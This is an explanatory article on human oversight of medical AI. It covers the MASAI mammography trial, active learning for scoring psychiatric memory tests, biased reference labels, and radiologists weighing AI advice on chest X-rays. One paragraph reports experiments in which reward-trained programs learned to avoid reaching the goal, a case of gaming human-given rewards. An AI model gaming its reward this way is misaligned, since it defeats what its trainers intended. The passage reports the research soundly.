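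The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, which covered less than a third of examinations, the program also marked suspicious spots, much as CAD does, but she was to read the images before switching on the marks. The researchers limited the marks to these scores because they worried that too many would distract her or cause false alarms. If an examination was in the riskiest 1 percent, she was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

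Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists to some extent, even though showing it to them might seem to invite automation bias. They hoped radiologists would miss fewer cancers when the score was high and recall fewer healthy women when it was low.

The scores separated the women remarkably well. These figures are for the first 40,000 women in the AI group, apart from 306 whose examinations the software failed to score:

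| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist who opened an examination with a score of 10 had a 1 in 14 chance of finding a cancer. That is high enough to justify her full attention, and CAD marks were never right often enough to do so.

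Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported results for all the women. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, or 44 percent fewer with AI. They found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without (5.0 per 1,000), a rise of 29 percent. They recalled nearly the same number of healthy women, 772 with AI and 765 without.

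It is hard to tell how much of this came from better software and how much from the way the trial used it. Hernström and colleagues mention two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist with AI found only 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that the software, or how the radiologists worked with it, may explain the difference. In one of those studies, radiologists saw the AI's findings only when they met to discuss cases it had flagged, while in MASAI they had them while reading the mammograms.

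### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, who is then treated unnecessarily. In MASAI, in situ cancers rose from 45 to 68, although none of the increase was in the lowest grade, and invasive cancers rose from 217 to 270.

The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

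| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, meaning that its first aim was to show that the new method is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit in advance at 20 percent more interval cancers than with double reading, or a ratio of 1.2, after weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. The limit depends on a judgment about how much the saved work is worth, and someone else might have set a stricter one.

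The ratio was 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88. Interval cancers are rare, so a few more or fewer cases could change the ratio considerably. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.65 to 1.18. Screening with AI passed because the whole interval was below 1.2.

Showing that AI *reduces* interval cancers would require the whole range to lie below 1. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, including no change. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time.

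Press reports credited AI with reducing later cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The title of The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* makes a similar claim. Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, gives the counts as 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women does not establish that AI prevented any. The release also reports 27 percent fewer aggressive subtypes, based on even fewer cases, 43 against 59.

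The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it needs some care too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. AI may have helped radiologists catch some of them a screening round early, which could spare a woman harsher treatment. Others might never have harmed anyone, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. Later screening rounds should help show whether AI brings diagnoses forward, because if it does, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers next time.

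### What the radiologists added

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the trial does not support replacing health-care professionals, because at least one radiologist has to do the reading. The trial is strong evidence on the second test of oversight, and its comparison was unusually demanding. Radiologists with AI, mostly working alone, did at least as well as two radiologists without it.

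There was no group in which the AI worked alone, so the first test can only be estimated roughly. If the AI had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 2,875 of the first 40,000, including 208 with a cancer that the radiologists found. The radiologists recalled 861 women and found 244 cancers. They dismissed most of the false alarms and found 36 cancers in women with scores of 9 or lower. In the full trial, they recalled only 39 percent of the women in the riskiest 1 percent, even though they had been told to lean toward recall for that group. A higher cutoff would have given the AI fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. The radiologists may also have dismissed some real cancers that the AI had flagged, which would have surfaced later.

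They also had information that the AI lacked. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms had not risen. This suggests that radiologists did not trust high scores too much, since that would have led them to recall more healthy women. Trusting low scores too much would instead lead to more interval cancers. The later results gave no sign of an increase, although they cannot rule out a modest one. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on AI more over time if studies show it to be safe. The 16 radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced and all worked at one center with one AI program, so less experienced readers elsewhere might do worse.

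### Leaving the low scores to the AI

The MASAI results suggest that AI could reduce radiologists' workload further. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers in them. Leaving those examinations to the AI would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of 244 cancers, or 2.5 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind from Norway. Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial AI program on 30,724 past examinations from the national screening program, which had used a form of mammography that takes images in layers. They proposed sending radiologists only the scans the AI rates as high-risk, so a woman with a low-risk scan would get her result with no human in the loop. This would cut human reading by about 70 percent and miss 2.7 percent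 of the cancers that screening had found, close to what the Swedish figures imply.

Calculations from stored images can't show how radiologists would behave under such a system, where they would read far fewer scans and a much larger share would contain cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that such a list would shift a radiologist's threshold for recall without her noticing. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a cancer missed on a scan that no person read. Lång and colleagues cited the unsettled law on AI reading alone as one reason to leave the decision to radiologists.

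Yao and Chae also discuss French work by Tourasse and colleagues that reverses the order, with AI rechecking mammograms that radiologists have classed as normal or benign. Britain is testing a more cautious approach than the Norwegian proposal. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites, in which AI replaces the second reader while the first remains human.

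When radiologists read the images, it would help them to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues tested software that sorts its predictions into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in one zone and negative predictions in another. In the third, the uncertain zone, radiologists are advised to use their own judgment. This resembles deferral, in which the AI passes a case to a human, except that here the radiologist reads every case.

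Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, reports that average sensitivity was 95 percent with the zones, 73.3 percent with ordinary AI and 61.7 percent without AI. Specificity did not change significantly. The differences in sensitivity are large, but the results come from a conference talk, and the test cases cannot have resembled a normal screening list. When radiologists without AI judged a mammogram negative, they were right only 66.4 percent of the time, whereas more than 99 percent of women in real screening have no breast cancer. Bahl herself called for larger studies in more varied populations.

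## People who train the model: scoring memory tests in psychiatry

In the breast-screening trials, radiologists checked the output of software that other people had already trained. People can also step in earlier, by choosing, labeling and correcting the examples a model learns from. Psychiatric researchers have tried this with a memory test in which a patient listens to a short story and retells it. There is no independent check, like a biopsy, on how well someone retold a story, so the researchers have to treat human ratings as the right answers.

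### Who controls the learning

Traditionally, specialists label a large batch of examples, engineers train a model on it, and the specialists see the result some time later. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey et al., 2023) sorts closer forms of cooperation by who controls the learning. In *active learning*, the program selects the examples and a person labels them. In *interactive machine learning*, the two share control, and the person corrects the model's output in frequent small steps. In *machine teaching*, an expert decides what the model should learn and picks examples that convey it.

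A psychologist who wants a program to score story recalls could work in any of these ways. With active learning, she would score the recalls the program selected. With interactive machine learning, she would correct a score that seemed wrong and see at once how the others changed. With machine teaching, she might decide that the program must first learn to tell a story's main events from its minor details, and put together examples to teach it that.

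*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after the person's input, in only one aspect and by a small amount. The person can therefore tell what her correction did and adjust the next one. The paper contrasts this with a project in which engineers helped biochemists sort proteins into groups. The engineers computed a grouping and took it to a meeting with the biochemists, who might object that two proteins belonged apart or that a group was too small. The engineers then computed another grouping for the next meeting. The engineers found this so slow that they wrote software for trying out many groupings in one sitting.

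Crayons, an image tool that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, shows how the faster cycle works. A user who wants to separate a hand from its background brushes over a few pixels of each. The program trains on those pixels and immediately divides the whole image into hand and background. If it gets the edges of the hand wrong, the user brushes over them and the program retrains. Most users said they were looking for the parts that the program had misclassified, so they added examples where the model needed them, although they knew nothing about machine learning.

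Training a program can also change the person who trains it. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn a musician's gestures into sounds. While training it to recognize her bowing, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students who used the program changed their musical goals to suit what it could learn. That does no harm in music, but a psychologist who gradually changed her scoring to suit a program would give up the independent judgment that its developers needed from her. It would also be hard to tell how well she scores without the program, and the second test of oversight requires knowing that.

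### Choosing what to label

In active learning, people label a small starting set of examples, and a model trains on it. The model then makes predictions for all the unlabeled examples, and a rule selects the ones whose labels should improve the model most. A person labels them, they join the training set, and the model trains again. This repeats until the money runs out or accuracy stops improving. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on eye damage from diabetes, sets the batch at 50 images a round.

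Many such rules use *uncertainty sampling*, which means they select the examples the model is most uncertain about. Uncertainty can be measured in several ways. Suppose a model sorts recalls into poor, fair and good, and gives each category a probability. Call the probabilities p1, p2 and p3, from largest to smallest. They are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for recall A, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for recall B.

| Measure | Formula | Recall A | Recall B | Which recall to label first |
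|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Margin (a smaller value means more uncertainty) | p1 − p2 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Entropy | −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + p3 ln p3) | 1.03 | 0.69 | A |

Least confidence uses only the top category's probability, which is 0.5 for both recalls. Margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, which is zero for recall B. Entropy uses all the categories and is highest when their probabilities are equal. It is measured here in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Recall A's entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three categories. Recall B's is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.69 nats, because the model gives one category a probability of zero.

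The choice between them depends on what the model needs to learn. A label for recall B helps locate the boundary between two categories, while a label for recall A helps with a case in which any answer is still possible. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, found that people who choose their own examples prefer ones that would settle a doubt between two options, a preference closer to margin than to entropy. The choice makes no difference when there are only two categories, because all three measures then rank the examples the same way.

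A serious weakness of uncertainty sampling is that its measures all come from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the example ranks low and nobody labels it. The eye-disease software draws a box around each lesion it detects and gives the box a confidence score. One of its selection rules averages those scores and sends the images with the lowest averages to an expert. Lesions the software misses have no boxes, so they don't affect the average. An image with one confident box and three missed lesions may therefore seem not to need an expert, much as an unmarked mammogram reassured the readers in the British study.

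*Diversity sampling*, a partial remedy, selects examples that differ from everything labeled so far, whatever the model's confidence. *RELEAP*, a 2026 system for choosing patients' health records to label, scores each unlabeled patient higher the further they are from the nearest labeled ones, then combines this score with measures of uncertainty. Manning's *concept Diversity Sampling in category machine learning*, a publisher's extract from a textbook, explains why people often combine the two methods. Uncertainty sampling may keep selecting examples from one stretch of the boundary between categories, while diversity sampling may pick unusual examples so far from the boundary that their labels change nothing.

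In experiments, choosing examples this way usually works better than choosing them at random. *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) compares models trained on just 9.24 percent of the images. The model misclassified 7.2 percent of test images when trained on examples selected by least confidence, and 9.4 percent when trained on examples selected at random. Steglich and Poppe (2026) used active learning to find relevant German newspaper articles about depression and schizophrenia. With only 100 to 150 labeled snippets, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.8, a measure that combines the share of relevant articles it found with the share of its finds that were relevant. The edge cases also forced the researchers to clarify what they meant by "relevant".

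Many of these experiments, however, leave out the human. The researchers already have the labels, hide them from the program, and reveal each one when the program selects that example. *RELEAP* takes its labels from an automatic reference. *Cluster-based human-in-the-loop strategy for improving machine learning-based circulating tumor cell detection* (2025) reports two simulated experiments and one in which an expert labeled new images of cells. A simulation can show that a program selects useful examples, but it doesn't account for human labelers getting tired, making mistakes or quitting.

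### People are not oracles

Active learning theorists call the labeler an "oracle", who gives an answer whenever the program needs one. Amershi and colleagues object that "users are people, not oracles." Their main evidence is a 2010 study by Cakmak and colleagues in which people taught a robot new concepts by showing it examples. The robot learned faster when it could choose examples to ask about. But the people found the constant questions annoying and one-sided, and they understood less about how the robot was learning. Some said they had lost track of what they were teaching or had turned their brains off.

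These teachers were in the loop, since the robot could not learn without their answers. But in Kaber and Endsley's sense they were gradually falling out of it, because they no longer understood what was happening. The same could happen to a psychologist who scores one difficult recall after another, if the program sets the order and she cannot see the reason for it. She would then struggle to notice that the program was learning something wrong.

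People's habits also affect the models they train. Researchers have trained programs by having people reward or punish each action, and the people consistently gave more rewards than punishments. In one experiment, people were supposed to teach a simulated frog to reach water, but the task and the rewards ended when the frog arrived. A program that adds up its expected rewards over the long term can therefore do best by never reaching the water, even if no single reward was a mistake, and many such programs did learn to avoid the goal.

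A label also conveys very little of what an expert knows. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people saw paper mockups of an email-sorting program's explanations and could respond however they liked. Many of their about 500 comments suggested other features the program should use or different weights for the ones it had. A psychologist can say in one sentence that repeating a story's title doesn't count as remembering the story. If she can only give low scores, the program may need many examples to learn the same thing.

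### Scoring a retold story

Psychiatrists test memory for stories because schizophrenia tends to impair memory for words more than memory for images. *Applying speech technologies to assess verbal memory in patients* (Holmlund, Chandler and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly every set of neuropsychological tests for schizophrenia includes verbal memory. Trained staff usually score the story test by counting the pieces of information the patient recalls. Only a few versions of the test exist, and patients normally take it in a clinic or laboratory, so psychiatrists cannot use it to track a patient's memory from day to day.

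A program that scored the answers would allow frequent testing at home. Chandler, Foltz and colleagues built one for a phone app, described in *Safeguarding against spurious AI-based predictions* (2021). The user heard a story of about 74 words. Some stories had two characters, a problem and a resolution, while others gave instructions, such as how to clean a fish bowl. The user retold the story immediately, and sometimes again half an hour later. Three trained raters with clinical experience then scored transcripts of the 846 retellings from 1 (no details) to 6 (all the major details and almost all the minor ones).

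The model predicts the rating from three numbers: how many different words the person used, how many of those words were in the story, and how close the recall was to the story in meaning. To measure closeness in meaning, the program uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "bike" gets credit if the story had "bicycle". The model that predicts the rating is a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum fitted with a penalty on large weights.

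Chandler and colleagues tested the model on people whose recalls it had not seen in training. The correlation between its scores and the human ratings was 0.91, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall together perfectly. They then trained it on these recalls and tested it on 1,254 recalls from other people, including patients in a substance abuse program. The correlation was 0.86, and it was 0.84 when they trained on the new recalls and tested on the old ones.

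These are good results, but the 846 recalls came from only 104 people, of whom 79 were university students presumed to be healthy and 25 were patients. A correlation also doesn't reflect some kinds of error. If the program scored every recall one point too low, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Clinicians tracking changes in one patient might be able to tolerate this error, but those comparing a patient with a fixed cutoff could not.

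More recent programs rely more on language models. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* (2025) reports that people's recalls scored much higher against the story they had heard than against a different story. A program could pass this test without being able to tell a fair recall from a good one. Hasanli, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2026) compared computed scores with human scores, a more relevant test, in *Computational methods can significantly predict humans’ scoring of story recall details*.

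### Flagging the unusual recalls

Even with a high average correlation, the program can score an individual patient's recall badly wrong, so Chandler and colleagues looked for a way to pass doubtful cases to a person. Their model produces a single number, such as 4.2, rather than a probability for each rating. They could not use the measures of uncertainty described above, so they looked for unusual recalls instead.

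They used a method called an isolation forest. It picks one of the measurements at random, for example the number of different words, and splits the recalls at a random value. It keeps splitting until each recall is alone, and it repeats the process many times. An odd recall takes fewer splits to separate than a typical one, which has many near neighbors. The user sets how unusual a recall has to be before the program flags it.

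At the chosen setting, the program flagged 18 recalls, about 2 percent of the total. On these, the model's score differed from the human rating by an average of 1.34 points, a large gap on a scale from 1 to 6. Nine were not proper attempts at the task, for example because the person only said they could not remember. The other nine were valid, and the model's average error on them was higher, at 1.63 points. In some of these the person said very little, while in others the person talked at length but recalled the story poorly. A psychiatrist would probably want to hear those longer recalls herself.

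So the flag did find recalls on which the model was unreliable. But the isolation forest used the human rating as one of its measurements, and a clinic would not have that rating, since the program is meant to make it unnecessary. A recall with many words and a low rating stands out partly because of the rating. Chandler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a clinic could run the same method without the ratings, but they do not report how many of the 18 recalls it would still flag.

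They also tried a check that needs no rating. The number of words shared with the story and the similarity in meaning normally rise together, so a recall where one is high and the other low is suspect. Two of the recalls flagged this way had errors of roughly 2.5 to 3 points. In one, the person mixed correct details with invented ones and spoke incoherently. In the other, the person had only repeated the story's title, and the similarity measure had wrongly given it a high value. This fault in one of the model's inputs would not have shown up in the overall correlation.

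Neither result measures how many large errors the flag missed, so the flag's sensitivity is unknown. As with the heart sounds, a clinician who reviews only the flagged cases never sees the mistakes in the others.

If a clinician corrected all 18 flagged recalls perfectly, she would remove about 24 points of error in total (18 × 1.34), or about 0.03 points per recall across the 846 recalls. Leaving the 18 out didn't change the model's overall performance. The review could matter a great deal to a few patients without noticeably changing the averages researchers usually use to judge a model.

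The study measures error as distance from the human rating, so any such correction would also count as perfect. By this measure, the human reviewer cannot do worse than the AI alone, which is the first test of oversight. To learn whether reviewers improve the scores, researchers would need a standard independent of the reviewer, such as ratings from a separate panel or how the patient's condition later changed.

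### Half the labels

Chandler, Foltz and Elvevåg (2022), in *Improving the Applicability of AI for Psychiatric Applications through Human-in-the-loop Methodologies*, applied active learning to the scoring of story recalls and compared it with the traditional method of labeling a random selection. Active learning reached a given accuracy with less than half the training data. It also showed the researchers more clearly where the model was least confident and where it had gaps in its knowledge. Uncertainty sampling is a way to find low confidence, and diversity sampling is the usual way to find gaps.

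The saving may not matter much for this task. In the 2021 study, Chandler and colleagues also trained their model on random subsets of the recalls. With half of them, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, and with a quarter it was still 0.88. A model with three ingredients does not need many examples. If the 2022 model behaved similarly, discarding half the labels at random would have made little difference. Active learning is more useful when a model is more complicated or when each label takes a specialist a long time.

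One drawback is that it selects unusually difficult examples, which give a misleading picture of how the model will do on ordinary patients. To measure that, researchers need a separate random sample, which somebody also has to label.

Chandler and colleagues also claim that these methods may protect against *spurious predictions*, which are based on accidental patterns in the training data, and can help reduce the disparities that AI systems otherwise spread. The saving in labels is not evidence for either claim, so both depend on the reasoning behind them.

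That reasoning is plausible up to a point. Suppose few people in the training data speak a certain dialect. The model may be uncertain about their recalls, and active learning will then send more of those recalls to a person for scoring. The next version of the model should score such speakers' recalls more accurately. Random selection would have kept these speakers as rare in the training set as they were among the volunteers.

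For this to work, the pool must include speakers of the dialect. Selection can only draw on people the researchers recruited, and the 25 patients in the 2021 study were all outpatients in Louisiana. The model must also be uncertain about these speakers' recalls, or the program must identify the recalls as unusual. If the model confidently scores them too low because their words differ from the story's, uncertainty sampling will not select them. The human scorers must also be fair, because if they underrate the dialect, every label they add will train the model to underrate it too.

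Chandler and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2021. They warned that language differences might prevent the model from transferring to other cultures and advised testing it on each new population before using it there.

### When the labels are wrong

*Evaluating the Machine Learning Literature*, a guide for psychiatrists, warns that a model can only be as accurate as its training labels, and that psychiatric diagnoses are highly subjective. The warning about labels is slightly too strong, because if raters are sometimes a point too generous and sometimes a point too harsh, their errors tend to cancel out over many examples. The model may then come closer to the average rating than any single rater does. But errors in the same direction do not cancel out, and the model learns to repeat them.

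AI can introduce errors of that kind. To save time, developers often show labelers an existing model's predictions and ask them to accept or correct each one. Suppose the model wrongly labels 100 diseased knees "healthy", and because of automation bias the labelers accept 60 of these labels. The next model then trains on 60 diseased knees labeled "healthy". If the developers labeled the test images the same way, repeating the mistake will raise the new model's score.

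Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, examined how much the choice of reference labels can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the images once with AI and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. In the AI sessions, the students had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the program's, a technique called cognitive forcing. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on only 70 percent of them.

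The AI had learned from the labels of a public collection of X-rays, and the 50 images came from the same collection. By those labels, the students were right 60.4 percent of the time without AI and 65.3 percent with it. Using AI therefore met the second test of oversight, doing better than the human alone, but not the first, because the students would have scored 70 percent by accepting every AI suggestion.

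A radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the images again, without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic. They also judged that five knees labeled "healthy" had arthritis, but did not judge any knee labeled arthritic to be healthy.

| Reference labels | Images | Students without AI | Students with AI |
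|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain from AI was about half as large by the panel's grades, and it could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, where an answer counted as correct if it matched labels like those the AI had learned from. The higher percentages in the second row do not mean that the students were good at the task. Of the 27 remaining knees, 21 had arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8 percent.

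The AI may still have helped. A real gain is harder to detect with only 27 images, and the odds of a correct answer rose by a similar amount by either standard (23 percent and 16 percent). The panel is also an imperfect standard. Before its members discussed the images, their agreement on whether a knee was arthritic was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tended to give higher grades than those in the collection, so the five changed labels may reflect stricter grading rather than errors in the collection.

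The doubtful knees are also a problem for active learning, because a model is likely to be uncertain about the same images that divide the experts. Uncertainty sampling will therefore tend to send people the examples they are least able to label reliably. Asking several people about each one would help, but it would reduce the number of labels that active learning saves. Developers should also have people label a random share of examples without seeing the AI's suggestion, to measure how much the suggestions influence them.

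### Learning from clinicians at work

In *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026) argue for "human-assisted AI", in which clinicians keep correcting a system while they use it, rather than only labeling data in a laboratory. One aim is to correct for data drift as patients and clinical practice change. Clinicians would give the system small, repeated pieces of feedback, add what they already know about the illness, and supply new data when it is relevant.

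Chandler and colleagues had sketched a system of this kind in 2021. The program would pass an unusual recall to a clinician instead of scoring it. The clinician could correct a faulty measurement or give the recall a label of her own. The program would learn from this, so that similar cases might not need a human check in future. This saves time, but if the clinician makes one mistake, the program may repeat it on later patients without anyone reviewing it.

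Her corrections would also differ from the ratings in the 2021 study. Those raters had the job of scoring recalls, while a clinician is busy and may have the program's other scores in front of her. If she corrects only the scores that look wrong, plausible errors will stay in the data as though she had approved them. The work on knees suggests that developers should keep some independent ratings to compare with hers.

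In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (2026), people with psychosis discussed software that warns of a relapse. Many wanted a human to supervise it, and they suggested that patients, clinicians, relatives or friends should be able to report wrong warnings. One would try such a system if "able to have my view taken into account." Patients know things about their own state that no rater can see, although one participant said the patient would have to be in the right frame of mind. When the patient and the clinician disagree about a warning, someone still has to decide whose report the model should learn from.

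Very little of this has reached patients. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a 2025 review, covered studies with between 18 and 1,027 participants. Only one was a randomized trial, and missing data put it at high risk of bias. In August 2026 a group of specialists wrote in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* that most AI tools in psychiatry were still stuck between development and routine use. Chandler and colleagues did not test their review step with clinicians in 2021, so it is unknown whether clinicians would catch the program's errors, or how much of the time saved on scoring reviewing would take up. A trial could measure both by giving some clinics the program alone and others the program with review. Raters who had seen neither set of scores would then judge a random sample of recalls from both groups.

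## Chest X-rays: combining two opinions and handing over cases

Reviewing an AI's output is worth a clinician's time only if the clinician is right on enough of the cases the AI gets wrong. Chest X-rays are good for testing this because radiologists and AI programs read them about equally well, and researchers can collect both opinions on the same image.

### When a second opinion can help

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each check the same 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. The radiologist is wrong on 200 and the AI on 100, including 20 that both get wrong. So only the radiologist is wrong on 180, only the AI is wrong on 80, and both are right on 720.

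When a question has only two possible answers, a radiologist and an AI that are both wrong give the same answer, so nothing draws her attention to the 20 images they both get wrong. She can change the result only on the 260 where they disagree. The AI is right on 180 of those, so if she always defers to it, the pair gets 900 right (these 180 plus the 720 they both get right), the same as the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to decide more than 180 of the 260 (69 percent) correctly. Tossing a coin would get about 130 of them right, for a total of about 850.

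The second test of oversight, doing at least as well as the human alone, is much easier to pass. She would get 800 right by herself, so she only has to decide correctly on 80 of the 260 images where she initially disagreed with the AI. Flipping a coin would do better than that. Beating the AI alone is hard because she has to give up her own answer on most of those 260 images and still recognize the 80 on which she was right.

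Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, the pair would get 980 right, because of the 20 shared errors. If the two made the same number of errors as before but more of them fell on the same images, she would have less to gain:

| Images both get wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements where the AI is right | Share she must settle correctly to beat the AI | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
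| 20 | 260 | 180 | more than 69% | 980 |
| 60 | 180 | 140 | more than 78% | 940 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | impossible | 900 |

In the last row, the radiologist is also wrong on every image the AI gets wrong, so her review can only leave the AI's result unchanged or make it worse.

If the errors were unrelated, 20 would be shared by chance (20 percent of 100). The real overlap is probably larger, because some images are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program, each tested a million times, failed together much more often than they would have by chance. It also cites evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI.

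They propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model, although the method would work for any diagnostic program. Clinicians record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, and the hospital compares both with a reference standard. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, roughly half as many.

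Shared errors are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a pair whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000, which is more diagnoses than most hospitals could check.

A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that clinicians will settle the disagreements well. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone.

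### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each of several findings.

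The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Most read 60 cases once each, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. Before starting, every radiologist saw 50 examples of the AI's output and learned that it used only the X-ray.

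For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

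The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its *AUC* was 0.85, meaning it had an 85 percent chance of giving a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Optimally combining the AI's score with a radiologist's opinion would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's score didn't reflect.

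Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not change significantly. Seeing the patient's history did help, bringing their probabilities 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient on average, and seeing the AI's output made them about 4 percent slower.

This average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

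### How the radiologists misread the AI

More information should not make a perfectly rational person less accurate on average. By Bayes' theorem, which the Leeds program also used, she should multiply her own odds that the patient has the finding by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more common that AI score is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for mistakes by giving each part a weight:

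final odds = (AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d

For a perfect Bayesian, the weight on the AI's score (b) and the weight on one's own estimate (d) are both 1. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. If a radiologist thinks the chance of a finding is 20 percent (odds of 0.25), and the AI's score is four times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it, her odds should rise to 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 50 percent. With the estimated weights, they rise to only 4^0.26 × 0.25^0.88 = 0.42, or about 30 percent.

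Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI's advice too little weight *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. It wastes information, but it can't explain why the AI made some of the radiologists' judgments worse, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction.

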